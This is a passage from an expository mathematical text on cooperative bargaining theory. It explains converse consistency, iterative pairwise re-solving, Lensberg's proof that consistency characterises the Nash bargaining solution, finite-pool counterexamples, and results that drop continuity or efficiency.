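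*Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* has another example, generated by $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Efficient agreements have the form $(s,1-s,s)$, and those with $s$ from one half up to, but not including, 1 pass every pair check. The product $s^2(1-s)$ is largest at $s=\tfrac23$, so here wrong agreements pass on both sides of the right one. (The paper gives the Nash point as $(1,1,1)$, which is not feasible in this problem and must be a slip.)

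### Converse consistency

We can infer that an agreement is right for the whole group from its being right for every pair only if the rule has a property called converse consistency. A rule has this property if it picks a feasible agreement for the full group whenever that agreement gives each pair what the rule would give them in their slice. Serrano and Shimomura explain that this property appeals to an arbitrator, who could impose such a rule on a society by making sure that it holds for every pair.

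Thomson finds converse consistency less compelling as a norm than consistency, but useful for computation. The Nash solution is conversely consistent on problems with smooth boundaries, but not in general. On the smooth problems, Harsanyi's theorem is an instance of what Thomson calls the Elevator Lemma. If $F$ chooses an agreement for the full group, consistency implies that $F$ also chooses its restriction to each pair. Since $F$ and $N$ coincide for pairs, $N$ chooses the same restrictions, and converse consistency of $N$ then implies that $N$ chooses the original agreement for the full group.

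The egalitarian rule, by contrast, is conversely consistent but not consistent. If an agreement gives everyone a positive gain and passes the egalitarian check for every pair, then all gains are equal. They cannot all be raised further, because any two parties could then gain with the others held fixed, and that pair would fail its check, so the agreement is the egalitarian one. Under this rule, a wrong agreement therefore never passes every pair check, but the right one can fail, as it does on the box in the previous section.

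Chun (2002), in *The Converse Consistency Principle in Bargaining*, used converse consistency to characterise the egalitarian rule in two ways. His definition requires the agreement to pass for every smaller group, not just pairs. With three parties, the only other smaller groups are single parties, and any efficient agreement passes for them. The two definitions therefore give the same result in the kinked example.

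The Nash solution fails converse consistency, and replacing its product with another efficient criterion is not a general remedy. Chun (2020), in *Some Impossibility Results on the Converse Consistency Principle in Bargaining*, proved that no efficient rule satisfies both converse consistency and contraction independence. Nor does any efficient rule satisfy both converse consistency and individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set expands only in its favour. The leximin rule is efficient and monotonic in this sense, so it must fail converse consistency, as it does in the workshop example. At $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$ no pair can raise its smaller gain, or raise its larger gain without lowering the smaller, but the leximin rule picks $(1,1,1)$ for the full group.

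### Re-solving pairs in turn

Pair checks can only confirm or reject a proposed agreement. To find an agreement that passes, Thomson suggests starting from any feasible agreement, visiting the pairs in turn, and replacing each pair's gains with the rule's solution for that pair's current slice.

Take the problem $x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6$ and start from $(1,1,2)$. Parties 1 and 2 already divide their two units of the resource equally, so begin with parties 1 and 3. They use five units between them. The Nash solution gives each of them 2.5 units, so party 1 gains 2.5 and party 3 gains 1.25. The next steps work in the same way:

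| Pair re-solved | Gains afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | (2.5, 1, 1.25) | 3.13 |
| 2 and 3 | (2.5, 1.75, 0.875) | 3.83 |
| 1 and 2 | (2.125, 2.125, 0.875) | 3.95 |
| 1 and 3 | (1.938, 2.125, 0.969) | 3.989 |
| 2 and 3 | (1.938, 2.031, 1.016) | 3.997 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.984, 1.984, 1.016) | 3.999 |

The gains approach the Nash solution $(2,2,1)$, where the product is 4. Each round of three visits shrinks the remaining error by a factor of eight. Party 3's gain starts 1 above its final value, is 0.125 below it after one round, and is about 0.016 above it after two.

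A visit never lowers the product, because it maximises the product of two of the factors and leaves the rest unchanged. Re-solving a pair that fails the check strictly raises the product. On a smooth problem of the kind used in the proof above, repeated rounds from a start at which everyone gains therefore lead to the Nash solution. It is the only agreement at which no visit raises the product.

With the workshop and its neighbours, the procedure can stop before it reaches the Nash solution. It never moves from $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$. From $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$, the outcome depends on which pair goes first. If the two neighbours go first, they raise their gains to 1.25 each, and the procedure stops there with a product of 0.78. If neighbour 1 and the workshop go first, they move to 1 each. Neighbour 2 and the workshop then settle on 1 each, and the procedure reaches the Nash solution, $(1,1,1)$. Thomson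 reports that procedures of this type converge in some models of fair allocation and not in others.

Each two-party problem is easy, but a group of $n$ parties contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten parties and 499,500 for 1,000. A single round of the procedure re-solves every pair, and one round is seldom enough because re-solving one pair can undo an earlier match. Checking a given agreement can take less work. If the agreement lies on a smooth part of the boundary and everyone gains, it's enough to compare party 1 with 2, party 2 with 3 and so on, because the equalities $p_ix_i=p_jx_j$ for consecutive parties imply the same equality for every pair. That takes 999 checks for 1,000 parties. If the agreement is at a kink, checking all 499,500 pairs may still not be enough.

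Someone who knows the whole feasible set can test an agreement without checking pairs. An agreement $x$ with positive gains is the Nash solution exactly when the largest value of $\sum_i y_i/x_i$ over all $y$ in $T$ is $n$. This is the same bound that appears in the proof of Nash's theorem, after rescaling every gain at $x$ to 1. For $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$ the sum reaches $0.8+0.8+2=3.6$ at $(1,1,1)$, which exceeds 3, so the agreement fails this test although it passed every pair check. But this test requires knowing what all the parties could achieve by changing their gains together, whereas a pair check requires knowing only what two of them can achieve while the others' gains stay fixed.

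## Why only the Nash solution passes: the proof step by step

Harsanyi's theorem extends the Nash solution from pairs to larger groups, but it assumes that pairs already use it. Lensberg proved without this assumption that, when the pool of potential parties is unlimited, a rule satisfies efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency if and only if it is the Nash solution.

Efficiency and scale invariance are two of Nash's original conditions. Anonymity is a stronger form of his symmetry condition, and consistency replaces contraction independence. The Nash solution meets all four conditions. It is consistent because the departed parties' gains are fixed, so they are only a constant factor in the product being maximized. Showing that no other rule meets all four is harder, because none of the conditions involves a product, and consistency only requires a rule's outcomes for large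 and small groups to agree with each other.

Lensberg's proof, like the earlier proof of Nash's theorem, starts from a larger problem that is easy to solve. But Lensberg's larger problem has more parties, and the original problem $S$ is one of its slices, so the proof uses consistency instead of contraction independence to infer the outcome for $S$ from the outcome of the larger problem.

From here on, $F$ is any rule that satisfies the four conditions.

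### Rescaling to equal gains

Suppose two parties share four units of a resource. Party 1 needs one unit for each unit of gain, party 2 needs two, and party 2 cannot gain more than 1.5:

$$x_1+2x_2\le 4,\qquad x_2\le 1.5 .$$

The Nash solution is $(2,1)$. Now measure party 1's gain in a unit twice as large, which halves all its numbers. The problem becomes

$$x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_2\le 1.5,$$

and its Nash solution is $(1,1)$. If $F$ picks $(1,1)$ here, scale invariance implies that it picks $(2,1)$ in the original problem.

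The same kind of change turns the Nash outcome of any problem into $(1,\dots,1)$, so we only need to show that $F$ agrees with the Nash solution on problems where the Nash outcome gives everyone the same gain $a$.

In a two-party problem of this kind, no agreement gives the parties more than $2a$ in total, for the reason given in the proof of Nash's theorem. So $S$ lies on or below the line $x_1+x_2=2a$ and touches it at $(a,a)$. The boundary of $S$ may follow the line for some distance on both sides of that point, or it may leave the line there, at a corner or in a curve. Lensberg proves the straight case first and then uses it to prove the others.

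### Copying the problem around the circle

Take the rescaled problem $S$ above. Its efficient agreements form a straight line from $(2,0)$ to $(0.5,1.5)$, and $(1,1)$ lies inside that line.

Anonymity and efficiency do not settle this problem directly, because party 1 can gain up to 2 and party 2 only 1.5. Because of this difference, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them about 1.14 and 0.86. Lensberg brings in more parties to rule out such outcomes.

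Here one more party is enough. We place parties 1, 2 and 3 in a circle and make three copies of $S$. In each copy, two neighbours face the original problem while the third party gets 1.

| Copy | Party in the role of party 1 | Party in the role of party 2 | Party held at 1 | Ends of the efficient line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2, 0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1) |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0.5, 1.5) |
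| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 | (0, 1, 2) and (1.5, 1, 0.5) |

Let $T$ contain all three copies, every lottery over their points, and every outcome the parties can reach from these by discarding gains. Geometrically, $T$ is the convex hull of the copies with free disposal added.

We can find $F(T)$ by moving every party one seat round the circle. This turns the first copy into the second, the second into the third and the third into the first, so $T$ as a whole is unchanged. By anonymity, the outcome must also stay the same when the gains move one seat round, so all three gains must be equal. The gains sum to at most 3 in each copy, and therefore throughout $T$, so equal gains can be at most 1 each. The point $(1,1,1)$ is in $T$, so by efficiency $F(T)=(1,1,1)$.

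Now let party 3 leave with its gain of 1. The slice for parties 1 and 2 contains $S$, because the first copy is part of $T$. It could also contain more than $S$, since a lottery over the second and third copies can leave party 3 with 1 on average. To see that it adds nothing, note that every point in the three copies satisfies

$$x_1+x_2+x_3\le 3\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x_2+x_3\le 4 .$$

The second inequality, $2x_2+x_3\le 4$, also holds in all three copies. The first copy has $x_3=1$ and $x_2\le 1.5$. The second has $x_2+x_3\le 2$, so $2x_2+x_3$ is at most $4-x_3$. The third has $x_2=1$ and $x_3\le 2$. Lotteries and free disposal preserve both inequalities, so both hold throughout $T$. Setting $x_3=1$ gives $x_1+x_2\le 2$ and $x_2\le 1.5$, which is $S$ again.

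Since $F(T)=(1,1,1)$ and the slice is $S$, consistency gives $F(S)=(1,1)=N(S)$.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks $(1,1,1)$ in $T$, where each party's best possible gain is 2. But once party 3 has left, the rule gives the other two 1.14 and 0.86 instead of 1 each, so it violates consistency.

Nash's symmetry condition would not have been enough to settle $T$, because exchanging parties 1 and 2 changes the problem. The feasible point $(2,0,1)$ becomes $(0,2,1)$, which violates $2x_2+x_3\le 4$. A fully symmetric $T$ would not work either, because its slice at $x_3=1$ would be symmetric between parties 1 and 2, while the slice must be $S$, which is not symmetric. Anonymity works here because it covers rotations as well as complete symmetry, and $T$ is symmetric only under rotation.

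### How many parties the copying needs

The number of parties depends on how long the boundary stays straight around $(a,a)$. Let $\delta$ be a positive number such that the boundary of $S$ contains the whole segment from $(a+\delta,\,a-\delta)$ to $(a-\delta,\,a+\delta)$. Lensberg shows that a circle of $n$ parties is large enough if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{a}{\delta}+1 .$$

In the example $a=1$. The boundary is straight for a distance of 1 in party 1's favour, but only for 0.5 in party 2's favour. $\delta$ is the shorter distance, 0.5, so $n\ge 3$. If party 2's limit were 1.1 instead of 1.5, $\delta$ would be 0.1, and the construction would need $1/0.1+1=11$ parties.

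The bound comes from what the extra copies allow parties 1 and 2 to do. A circle of $n$ parties has $n$ copies. In copy $j$, parties $j$ and $j+1$ bargain with each other (party $n$ bargains with party 1), and everyone else gets $a$. At best, the two neighbours can trade gains one for one, so that party $j$ gets $a-b_j$ and party $j+1$ gets $a+b_j$, with $b_j$ between $-a$ and $a$.

A lottery gives copy $j$ some weight $w_j$, and the weights sum to 1. Parties 3 to $n$ have left, so each of them must end up with exactly $a$. Party 3 receives $w_2b_2$ through the second copy and gives up $w_3b_3$ through the third, so these amounts must be equal. The same holds for party 4 and the rest, which means that

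$$w_2b_2=w_3b_3=\dots=w_nb_n .$$

Call this common amount $t$. If $t$ is positive, party 2 gives up $t$, the departed parties pass it along the circle, and party 1 receives it. If $t$ is negative, the transfer goes the other way, from party 1 to party 2.

Each of the $n-1$ copies on this route has to carry the full amount. A copy with weight $w_j$ can carry at most $aw_j$, and the weights of these copies sum to $1-w_1$, so

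$$(n-1)\,|t|\ \le\ a\,(1-w_1).$$

Adding parties therefore makes the route longer and leaves less weight for each stage. Parties 1 and 2 end up with

$$w_1\,y+(1-w_1)(a,a)+(t,-t),$$

where $y$ is the point of $S$ they reach in the first copy. If $n-1\ge a/\delta$, then $|t|$ is at most $\delta(1-w_1)$. The last two terms together are then $1-w_1$ times a point on the straight stretch, so the result is an average of two points in $S$. Because $S$ is convex, it contains that average too, and the slice adds nothing to $S$.

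The bound cannot be improved for the problem with the limit of 1.1. Ten parties would leave nine copies on the route, and party 2 could reach $1+\tfrac19$, or about 1.11, which exceeds the limit. With eleven parties it can reach at most 1.1.

### When the straight stretch shrinks to nothing

Now lower party 2's limit to exactly 1:

$$x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_2\le 1 .$$

The Nash outcome is still $(1,1)$, but it is now a corner. The boundary is straight on one side of it and turns immediately on the other, so no positive $\delta$ works. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* notes that the number of parties required for the copying goes to infinity as the length of the straight stretch goes to zero.

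With any finite number of parties the slice is too large. By passing gain round the circle, party 2 can get $a/(n-1)$ more than its limit in $S$:

| Parties in the circle | Party 2's limit in the slice | Party 2's limit in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 1 |

Anonymity and efficiency still give everyone 1 in the large problem, and consistency still gives $(1,1)$ in the slice. But the slice is a different problem from $S$, so we still don't know the outcome in $S$.

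Contraction independence would close this gap immediately, because $S$ lies inside the slice and contains $(1,1)$. Continuity would also close it, because the slices approach $S$ as the circle grows and the outcome in each is $(1,1)$. Lensberg's theorem assumes neither condition, so he needs another construction for corners and curves.

### One more party and a cone

Lensberg's second lemma adds a single party. The proof builds a three-party problem whose slice is the awkward problem $S$ when the new party gets 1. The other relevant slices have straight boundaries near equal gains, and the copying argument has already settled such cases.

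For the corner problem above, let party 3 join with a gain of at most 1. Whenever party 3 accepts less than 1, party 2's limit rises by four times the amount that party 3 gives up. The feasible set $T$ is

$$x_1+x_2+x_3\le 3,\qquad x_3\le 1,\qquad x_2\le 1+4(1-x_3).$$

If party 3 leaves with a gain of 1, parties 1 and 2 face exactly the constraints $x_1+x_2\le 2$ and $x_2\le 1$. So it is enough to show that $F(T)=(1,1,1)$.

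Suppose $F$ picked some other point $z$. Since $(1,1,1)$ is feasible, efficiency requires that some party gain more than 1 at $z$. That party cannot be party 3. Say it is party 1, with a gain of 1.4.

Let party 1 leave with 1.4. The other two share what remains, so $x_2+x_3\le 1.6$. At the equal division $(0.8,0.8)$, party 3 is below its limit of 1 and party 2 is below its limit of 1.8, so only the limit on their sum matters nearby. The boundary is therefore straight around $(0.8,0.8)$, and by the copying argument $F$ picks that point. Consistency then requires $z=(1.4,\,0.8,\,0.8)$.

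If party 3 instead leaves the full problem with its 0.8, parties 1 and 2 share $x_1+x_2\le 2.2$. Party 2's limit is 1.8, so the boundary is straight around $(1.1,1.1)$. Here $F$ must give each of them 1.1, but at $z$ they get 1.4 and 0.8, so $z$ cannot be the outcome.

The same contradiction arises if party 1 or party 2 gains any amount between 1 and 3. If either received the whole 3, party 3 would leave with nothing, and $F$ would divide the 3 equally between parties 1 and 2. The only outcome left for $T$ is $(1,1,1)$, so consistency gives $F(S)=(1,1)$.

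For a general two-party problem with Nash outcome $(1,1)$, Lensberg obtains the third inequality from a cone. Place a copy of $S$ at height $x_3=1$ and mark the point $(0,0,1+\varepsilon)$ slightly above it. The cone consists of all rays from that point through the copy. It widens on the way down, and at height $x_3$ its cross-section is $S$ enlarged by the factor

$$\lambda = 1+\frac{1-x_3}{\varepsilon}.$$

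The problem $T$ consists of the points in the cone where every gain is nonnegative, $x_3\le 1$, and the three gains sum to at most 3. The factor of four in the example came from taking $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$.

$\varepsilon$ must be small enough that $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ lie strictly inside the cone. By convexity, all the points where the proof needs a straight stretch then lie strictly inside the cone too. At those points the shape of $S$ has no effect, and the parties can trade gains one for one. The shape of $S$ appears in full only when party 3 gets exactly 1.

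Vartiainen sketches a shorter argument that also uses a third party and a cone but makes no copies. It lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero and relies on continuity to control the outcome as the problem changes. Lensberg keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed and replaces continuity with the result for straight stretches, which required an unlimited supply of parties.

After undoing the change of units, $F$ agrees with the Nash solution on every two-party problem. Lensberg has now derived what Harsanyi assumed.

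### Groups of more than two

Harsanyi's theorem would finish the proof if $F$ were continuous. Without continuity, kinks in larger problems are still an obstacle. In the earlier example of a noisy workshop and its two neighbours, the Nash solution is $(1,1,1)$, but the agreement $(1.25,\,1.25,\,0.5)$ passes every pair check, so knowing how $F$ treats pairs is not enough to reject it.

A cone with one new party is enough. We add party 4, again with $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$. The four gains must sum to at most 4, party 4 can gain at most 1, and the other three parties' gains must lie in the workshop problem enlarged by the factor $1+4(1-x_4)$, where $x_4$ is party 4's gain. When party 4 gains 1, this factor is 1, so the other three face the original problem.

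Suppose $F$ picked $(1.25,\,1.25,\,0.5,\,1)$ in this larger problem, and the two neighbours left with 1.25 each. The workshop and party 4 would then have 1.5 to share, split as 0.5 and 1. In the original problem, the neighbours' guaranteed gains prevented the workshop from gaining more. Now party 4 can give up some of its gain, which enlarges the workshop problem and relaxes that limit. A split of 0.75 each gives a product of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for $(0.5,1)$. So $(0.75,0.75)$ is the Nash solution of their slice, and because $F$ agrees with the Nash solution for pairs, it cannot pick $(1.25,\,1.25,\,0.5,\,1)$.

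The general case follows the same argument. Let $S$ be a problem for $m$ parties with Nash outcome $(1,\dots,1)$. Add a newcomer $k$, making $n=m+1$ parties, and build $T$ with a cone as before, where the gains sum to at most $n$. Let $z=F(T)$.

1. The newcomer gets no more than anyone else. In $T$, the newcomer can transfer any part of its gain to any other party one for one, because lowering $x_k$ widens the cone. If $z_k$ were larger than $z_i$, a small transfer from $k$ to $i$ would raise the product of their gains. Then $z$ would not give these two the Nash solution of their slice, which contradicts consistency.
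2. The gains at $z$ sum to exactly $n$. Since the newcomer has the smallest gain, or ties for it, the other parties could raise their gains until the total reached $n$ without leaving $T$. Efficiency requires that they have done so.
3. Suppose the newcomer had less than 1. Then $z$ would lie strictly inside the cone, where only the limit on the total matters. If two parties had different gains there, a small transfer from the one with more to the one with less would raise their product, so by consistency all gains would have to be equal. But $n$ equal gains that sum to $n$ are all 1, and the newcomer was supposed to have less.
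4. So the newcomer has 1. Everyone else has at least that much, and the total is $n$, so $F(T)=(1,\dots,1)$.

The newcomer now leaves with 1, and the other $m$ parties face $S$. Consistency gives $F(S)=(1,\dots,1)=N(S)$, and by scale invariance the result also holds in the original units. For a group of one, the result follows from efficiency, which gives the lone party the most it can get.

### Where each assumption was used

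Scale invariance reduces every problem to one whose Nash outcome has equal gains. The copying argument doesn't use scale invariance, and Lensberg starts from the same lemma when he characterises the leximin rule. In two-party problems where the Nash outcome has equal gains, the leximin rule picks that outcome too. The two rules differ only when the Nash outcome has unequal gains, and the proof needs scale invariance to handle those problems.

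The proof uses anonymity once, in the copying argument, to show that the gains are equal around the circle. The cone arguments depend on anonymity only through that result.

Efficiency puts the outcome in the circle at the highest point where all parties get the same amount. In the cone arguments, it rules out any outcome that gives somebody less than 1 and nobody more than 1.

Consistency lets the proof infer the outcome of a slice from the outcome of the larger problem. For two-party problems, the proof needs only pairwise consistency, because exactly two parties remain in each slice. The final step for larger groups needs full consistency, because everyone except the newcomer remains. Pairwise consistency would connect the four-party workshop problem to its two-party slices, but not to the original three-party problem.

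The unlimited pool provides enough parties to form the circles, which have no maximum size because the straight stretch can be arbitrarily short. It also ensures that a newcomer is available for the cone, however large the group.

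## What changes with a limited pool of parties or weaker assumptions

The theorem is false if the pool of potential parties is finite. With a pool of two, consistency adds almost nothing, because when one party leaves, the other is alone, and any efficient rule is consistent in that case. Every efficient, anonymous and scale-invariant rule, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, therefore meets all four conditions. With a finite pool of three or more, consistency restricts the choice of rule more, but Lensberg shows that some rules other than the Nash solution still meet all four conditions.

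### A rule that differs from Nash on one problem

The counterexample for a pool of three uses the problem of the noisy workshop (party 3) and its two neighbours:

$$2x_1+x_3\le 3,\qquad 2x_2+x_3\le 3,\qquad x_3\le 1 .$$

Call this problem $W$. Its Nash solution is $(1,1,1)$, but every agreement on the segment between that point and $(1.5,1.5,0)$ passes the Nash check for every pair. Lensberg's rule picks the midpoint of this segment, $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$. For any problem obtained from $W$ by renaming the parties or changing their units, the rule picks this midpoint, transformed in the same way. For all other problems, it picks the Nash solution.

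The rule is efficient, because every point on that segment is efficient in $W$ and the Nash solution is efficient everywhere else.

Anonymity and scale invariance hold by construction, as long as the definition never gives two answers for one problem. It would give two answers if some renaming and rescaling turned $W$ into itself but moved the midpoint. The workshop is the only party that gets nothing at one end of the efficient segment, so the renaming must leave it in place. The units can't change either, because that would change somebody's best possible gain. That leaves only exchanging the two neighbours, which doesn't move the midpoint.

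The rule is consistent on $W$. When someone leaves, at most two parties remain, and the rule for them is the Nash solution. The midpoint passes every pair check, and it passes the checks for a lone party because it is efficient. The rescaled and renamed copies of $W$ pass for the same reasons. On every other problem, the rule is the Nash solution both before and after anyone leaves, because $W$ and its copies involve the whole pool and so cannot be slices of a larger problem. The rule is therefore consistent on those problems too, since the Nash solution is consistent.

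A fourth potential party would rule out this exception. $W$ would then be a slice of the four-party cone problem from the previous section, in which any consistent and efficient rule that uses the Nash solution for pairs gives everyone 1. When party 4 leaves, consistency requires the rule to choose $(1,1,1)$ in $W$. A rule could instead make an exception in a four-party problem, but a fifth potential party would prevent that in the same way. Exceptions are therefore possible only in the largest possible group, so an unlimited pool allows none.

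Lensberg describes the construction for every finite pool of three or more parties, with one workshop and $n-1$ neighbours. He gives each neighbour 1.5 at the end of the segment where the workshop gets nothing, whatever the size of the pool. This must be a slip, because with six parties the midpoint would be the Nash solution itself, and with eight or more it would fail the check for some groups. The construction works for every $n$ if each neighbour gets $n/(n-1)$ at that end, which is 1.5 when $n=3$.

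The same exception shows why pairwise consistency is too weak by itself, even with an unlimited pool. Suppose a rule picks the midpoint on $W$ and on its copies for every group of three, and the Nash solution on every other problem. Pairwise consistency places no condition linking groups of four to groups of three, so it doesn't require the rule to pick $(1,1,1)$ on $W$.

All these rules are discontinuous. Suppose each unit the workshop gains reduces a neighbour's gain by 0.4975 units instead of 0.5, so that the first two constraints become $2.01x_i+x_3\le 3.01$. The new problem is close to $W$ but isn't a copy of it, so the rule picks the Nash solution, which is still $(1,1,1)$. The workshop's gain doubles because this reduction changed by half a per cent.

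### Adding continuity

Continuity excludes such jumps. It requires that if a sequence of problems for one group converges to a problem $S$, the outcomes of those problems converge to $F(S)$. The Hausdorff distance is the standard measure of how close two problems are. Two sets are within a distance $h$ of each other if every point of either set lies within $h$ of some point of the other.

Lensberg proves that, with at least three potential parties, only the Nash solution is efficient, anonymous, scale invariant, continuous and pairwise consistent. The pool can be finite, and consistency need only hold for remaining groups of two. Vartiainen presents this version as the modern axiomatisation of the Nash solution.

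The proof needs only one extra party, even for two-party problems that previously required a long circle. Take again the problem $S$ from the copying argument,

$$x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_2\le 1.5,$$

whose Nash solution is $(1,1)$. Add party 3, with a gain of at most 1, and let party 2's limit rise steeply whenever party 3 accepts less than 1:

$$x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_3\le 1,\qquad x_2\le 1.5\left(1+\frac{1-x_3}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

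Call this problem $T^\varepsilon$. The last constraint comes from the same kind of cone as before, with its tip at height $1+\varepsilon$. This time $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The constraint then binds only in an ever thinner layer just below $x_3=1$, and $T^\varepsilon$ converges to the problem without it:

$$T^0:\qquad x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_3\le 1 .$$

The argument then runs as follows.

1. In $T^0$, parties 1 and 2 face $x_1+x_2\le 2$ whatever party 3 has. This slice is symmetric, so efficiency and anonymity give each of them 1. By pairwise consistency they also get 1 each in $T^0$, and efficiency gives party 3 its maximum. So $F(T^0)=(1,1,1)$.
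2. By continuity, $F(T^\varepsilon)$ converges to $(1,1,1)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.
3. Near $(1,1,1)$, party 2's gain is well below 1.5, so the last constraint doesn't bind. Party 3 can therefore rise to 1 at no cost to the others, and efficiency requires it to do so. For all small enough $\varepsilon$, party 3 gets exactly 1.
4. With party 3 held at 1, the slice for parties 1 and 2 is exactly $S$. Pairwise consistency then requires $F(T^\varepsilon)$ to give them $F(S)$.
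5. $F(S)$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The gains of parties 1 and 2 in $T^\varepsilon$ are therefore constant once $\varepsilon$ is small, and they converge to $(1,1)$. A constant sequence converges only to its own value, so $F(S)=(1,1)$.

The third step relies on the boundary of $S$ being straight around $(1,1)$. This is not true of the corner problem, in which party 2's limit is exactly 1, but problems in which party 2's limit is 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on converge to it. Each of these has the outcome $(1,1)$, so by continuity the corner problem does too. The same approximation works for every two-party problem whose Nash solution gives equal gains, and scale invariance extends the result to all other two-party problems.

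For groups of three or more, Harsanyi's theorem completes the proof, since all its assumptions now hold. Lensberg adds that Nash's original symmetry condition can replace anonymity in this version, because the proof uses anonymity only for the symmetric slice in the first step.

Continuity also has a practical appeal. Lensberg observes that someone who applied the leximin rule, which isn't continuous, in a cost-benefit analysis might worry about the quality of the data. The same worry applies to a rule that treats $W$ differently from every problem near it, since nobody could measure the cost of noise precisely enough to know whether they had $W$ or a problem close to it.

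### Thomson's objection to standard continuity

In *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, Thomson argues for replacing Hausdorff continuity with a weaker condition that fits better with consistency. Hausdorff continuity compares outcomes whenever the full problems are close, but consistency depends on their slices, which can be far apart even then.

The limiting argument contains such a case. With party 3 at 1, the slice of $T^\varepsilon$ is $S$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, so party 2 can gain at most 1.5. In $T^0$, the slice is the full triangle $x_1+x_2\le 2$, and party 2's maximum gain jumps to 2, even though the three-party problems $T^\varepsilon$ converge to $T^0$. Someone who believes that an agreement should depend on what the remaining parties could do with their slice has little reason to expect the outcomes to converge here.

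Thomson's continuity condition requires outcomes to converge only if the reduced problems along the sequence are well defined. He proves that the Nash solution is still the only rule that satisfies all the conditions when the pool is bounded, provided it contains at least three parties. Because his condition is weaker than standard continuity, this theorem is stronger, and it implies that Lensberg's counterexample, which meets the other conditions, violates even the weaker form of continuity.

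One difficulty for Thomson is that, as in $W$, solutions for pairs may not determine the outcome for three parties. If party 3's gain is fixed at $t$ and the other two parties use the Nash solution on the resulting slice of the feasible set, their agreements trace a path through the set as $t$ varies. Fixing party 1's or party 2's gain instead gives two more paths. If a rule is pairwise consistent and uses the Nash solution for pairs, its outcome must lie on all three paths.

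In the resource problem $x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6$, the paths meet only at $(2,2,1)$. In $W$, all three run along the segment from $(1,1,1)$ towards $(1.5,1.5,0)$, so selecting a point on it requires a further condition.

### Weakening or dropping efficiency

The efficiency axiom applies to groups of every size, but Lensberg shows that, with full consistency, it is enough to assume efficiency for groups of one. He calls this condition individual optimality. It requires the rule to give a lone party the most it can get.

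To see why this suffices, suppose a rule satisfies individual optimality and consistency but picks an inefficient agreement $x$ in some problem $T$. Then $T$ contains a point $y$ that gives nobody less than $x$ and gives some party $i$ more. By free disposal, $T$ also contains the point that gives party $i$ $y_i$ and everyone else their gains at $x$. Now let everyone except $i$ leave with their gains at $x$. Party $i$ can get at least $y_i > x_i$ in the slice, so individual optimality gives it more than $x_i$. But consistency requires that it get exactly $x_i$, a contradiction.

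The argument works for a pool of any size, but it needs consistency to hold when only one party remains, so pairwise consistency isn't enough. For example, a rule could give a lone party its maximum and give everyone zero in all larger groups. This rule is continuous, anonymous, scale invariant and pairwise consistent, and it satisfies individual optimality, but it leaves all the gains from bargaining unused whenever there are two or more parties.

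Lensberg values the weaker condition for its interpretation. Efficiency and contraction independence both assume that parties in conflict act rationally as a group, whereas individual optimality and consistency can rest on what each party would do in its own interest. The change matters less to someone who doubts that real negotiations end efficiently. Individual optimality is hard to dispute, so that person has to reject consistency for lone parties.

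Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, questions the assumption of efficiency, pointing out that parties without an arbitrator often settle inefficiently because of delay or because they don't know each other's utilities. He proposes removing efficiency from a theorem to see how much the result depends on it. If many new rules satisfy the remaining assumptions, the result depends heavily on efficiency.

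Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, prove that dropping efficiency from the conditions that characterize the Nash solution allows exactly one more rule, which always picks the disagreement point and so gives everyone zero. This rule meets the remaining conditions because renaming parties or changing units doesn't affect a vector of zeros, and if some parties leave with zero, the others still get zero.

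One wasteful rule in between gives everyone half of their Nash gain, but it is inconsistent. Suppose two parties share six units of a resource and each needs one unit for each unit of gain. The Nash solution gives them 3 each, so this rule gives them 1.5 each. If one leaves with 1.5, the other can have up to 4.5, and the rule now gives that party half of this, 2.25, instead of 1.5.

Any single-party problem is a rescaled copy of any other, so by anonymity and scale invariance a lone party always gets the same fraction $c$ of its maximum. If $c=1$, individual optimality holds and the rule is the Nash solution. If $c=0$, consistency gives zero to every party in every group, since any party could be the last one left.

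Fractions between 0 and 1 are harder to exclude, because some of them satisfy consistency on simple problems. With $c=\tfrac12$, two parties could take 2 units each and leave 2 of the 6 unused. If one of them leaves with its 2 units, 4 remain, and the other still gets 2 by taking half. With three parties, gains of 1.5 each are also consistent. Lensberg and Thomson's result implies that no rule can extend this pattern to all bargaining problems and still be anonymous, scale invariant and consistent.

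The leximin rule depends much more on efficiency. Driesen starts from a theorem that characterises it by efficiency, anonymity, consistency and individual monotonicity, and drops efficiency. The rules that satisfy the other three axioms form a family, each giving every party the smaller of its leximin gain and a fixed cap $\alpha$. In the box where the three parties can gain at most 1, 2 and 3, a cap of 1.5 changes the leximin outcome from $(1,2,3)$ to $(1,1.5,1.5)$. A fixed cap is ruled out in the Nash case because it violates scale invariance. If gains were measured in smaller units, the same cap would bind sooner.

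Strict individual rationality, a mild condition requiring that every party gain something from the agreement, rules out the disagreement rule. Driesen notes that adding it characterises the Nash solution without assuming efficiency. Alvin Roth had already replaced efficiency with this condition in Nash's original theorem, for a fixed set of parties, in *Individual Rationality & Nash Solution to Bargaining Problem* (1977).

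The table compares these results. Every row also assumes anonymity and scale invariance.

| Other conditions | Size of pool | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, consistency | Unlimited | Nash only |
| Efficiency, consistency | Finite, at least three | Nash and others, including Lensberg's counterexample |
| Efficiency, consistency | Two | Every efficient rule, including Kalai–Smorodinsky |
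| Efficiency, pairwise consistency | Unlimited | Nash and others that differ from it at kinks |
| Efficiency, pairwise consistency, standard continuity | At least three | Nash only |
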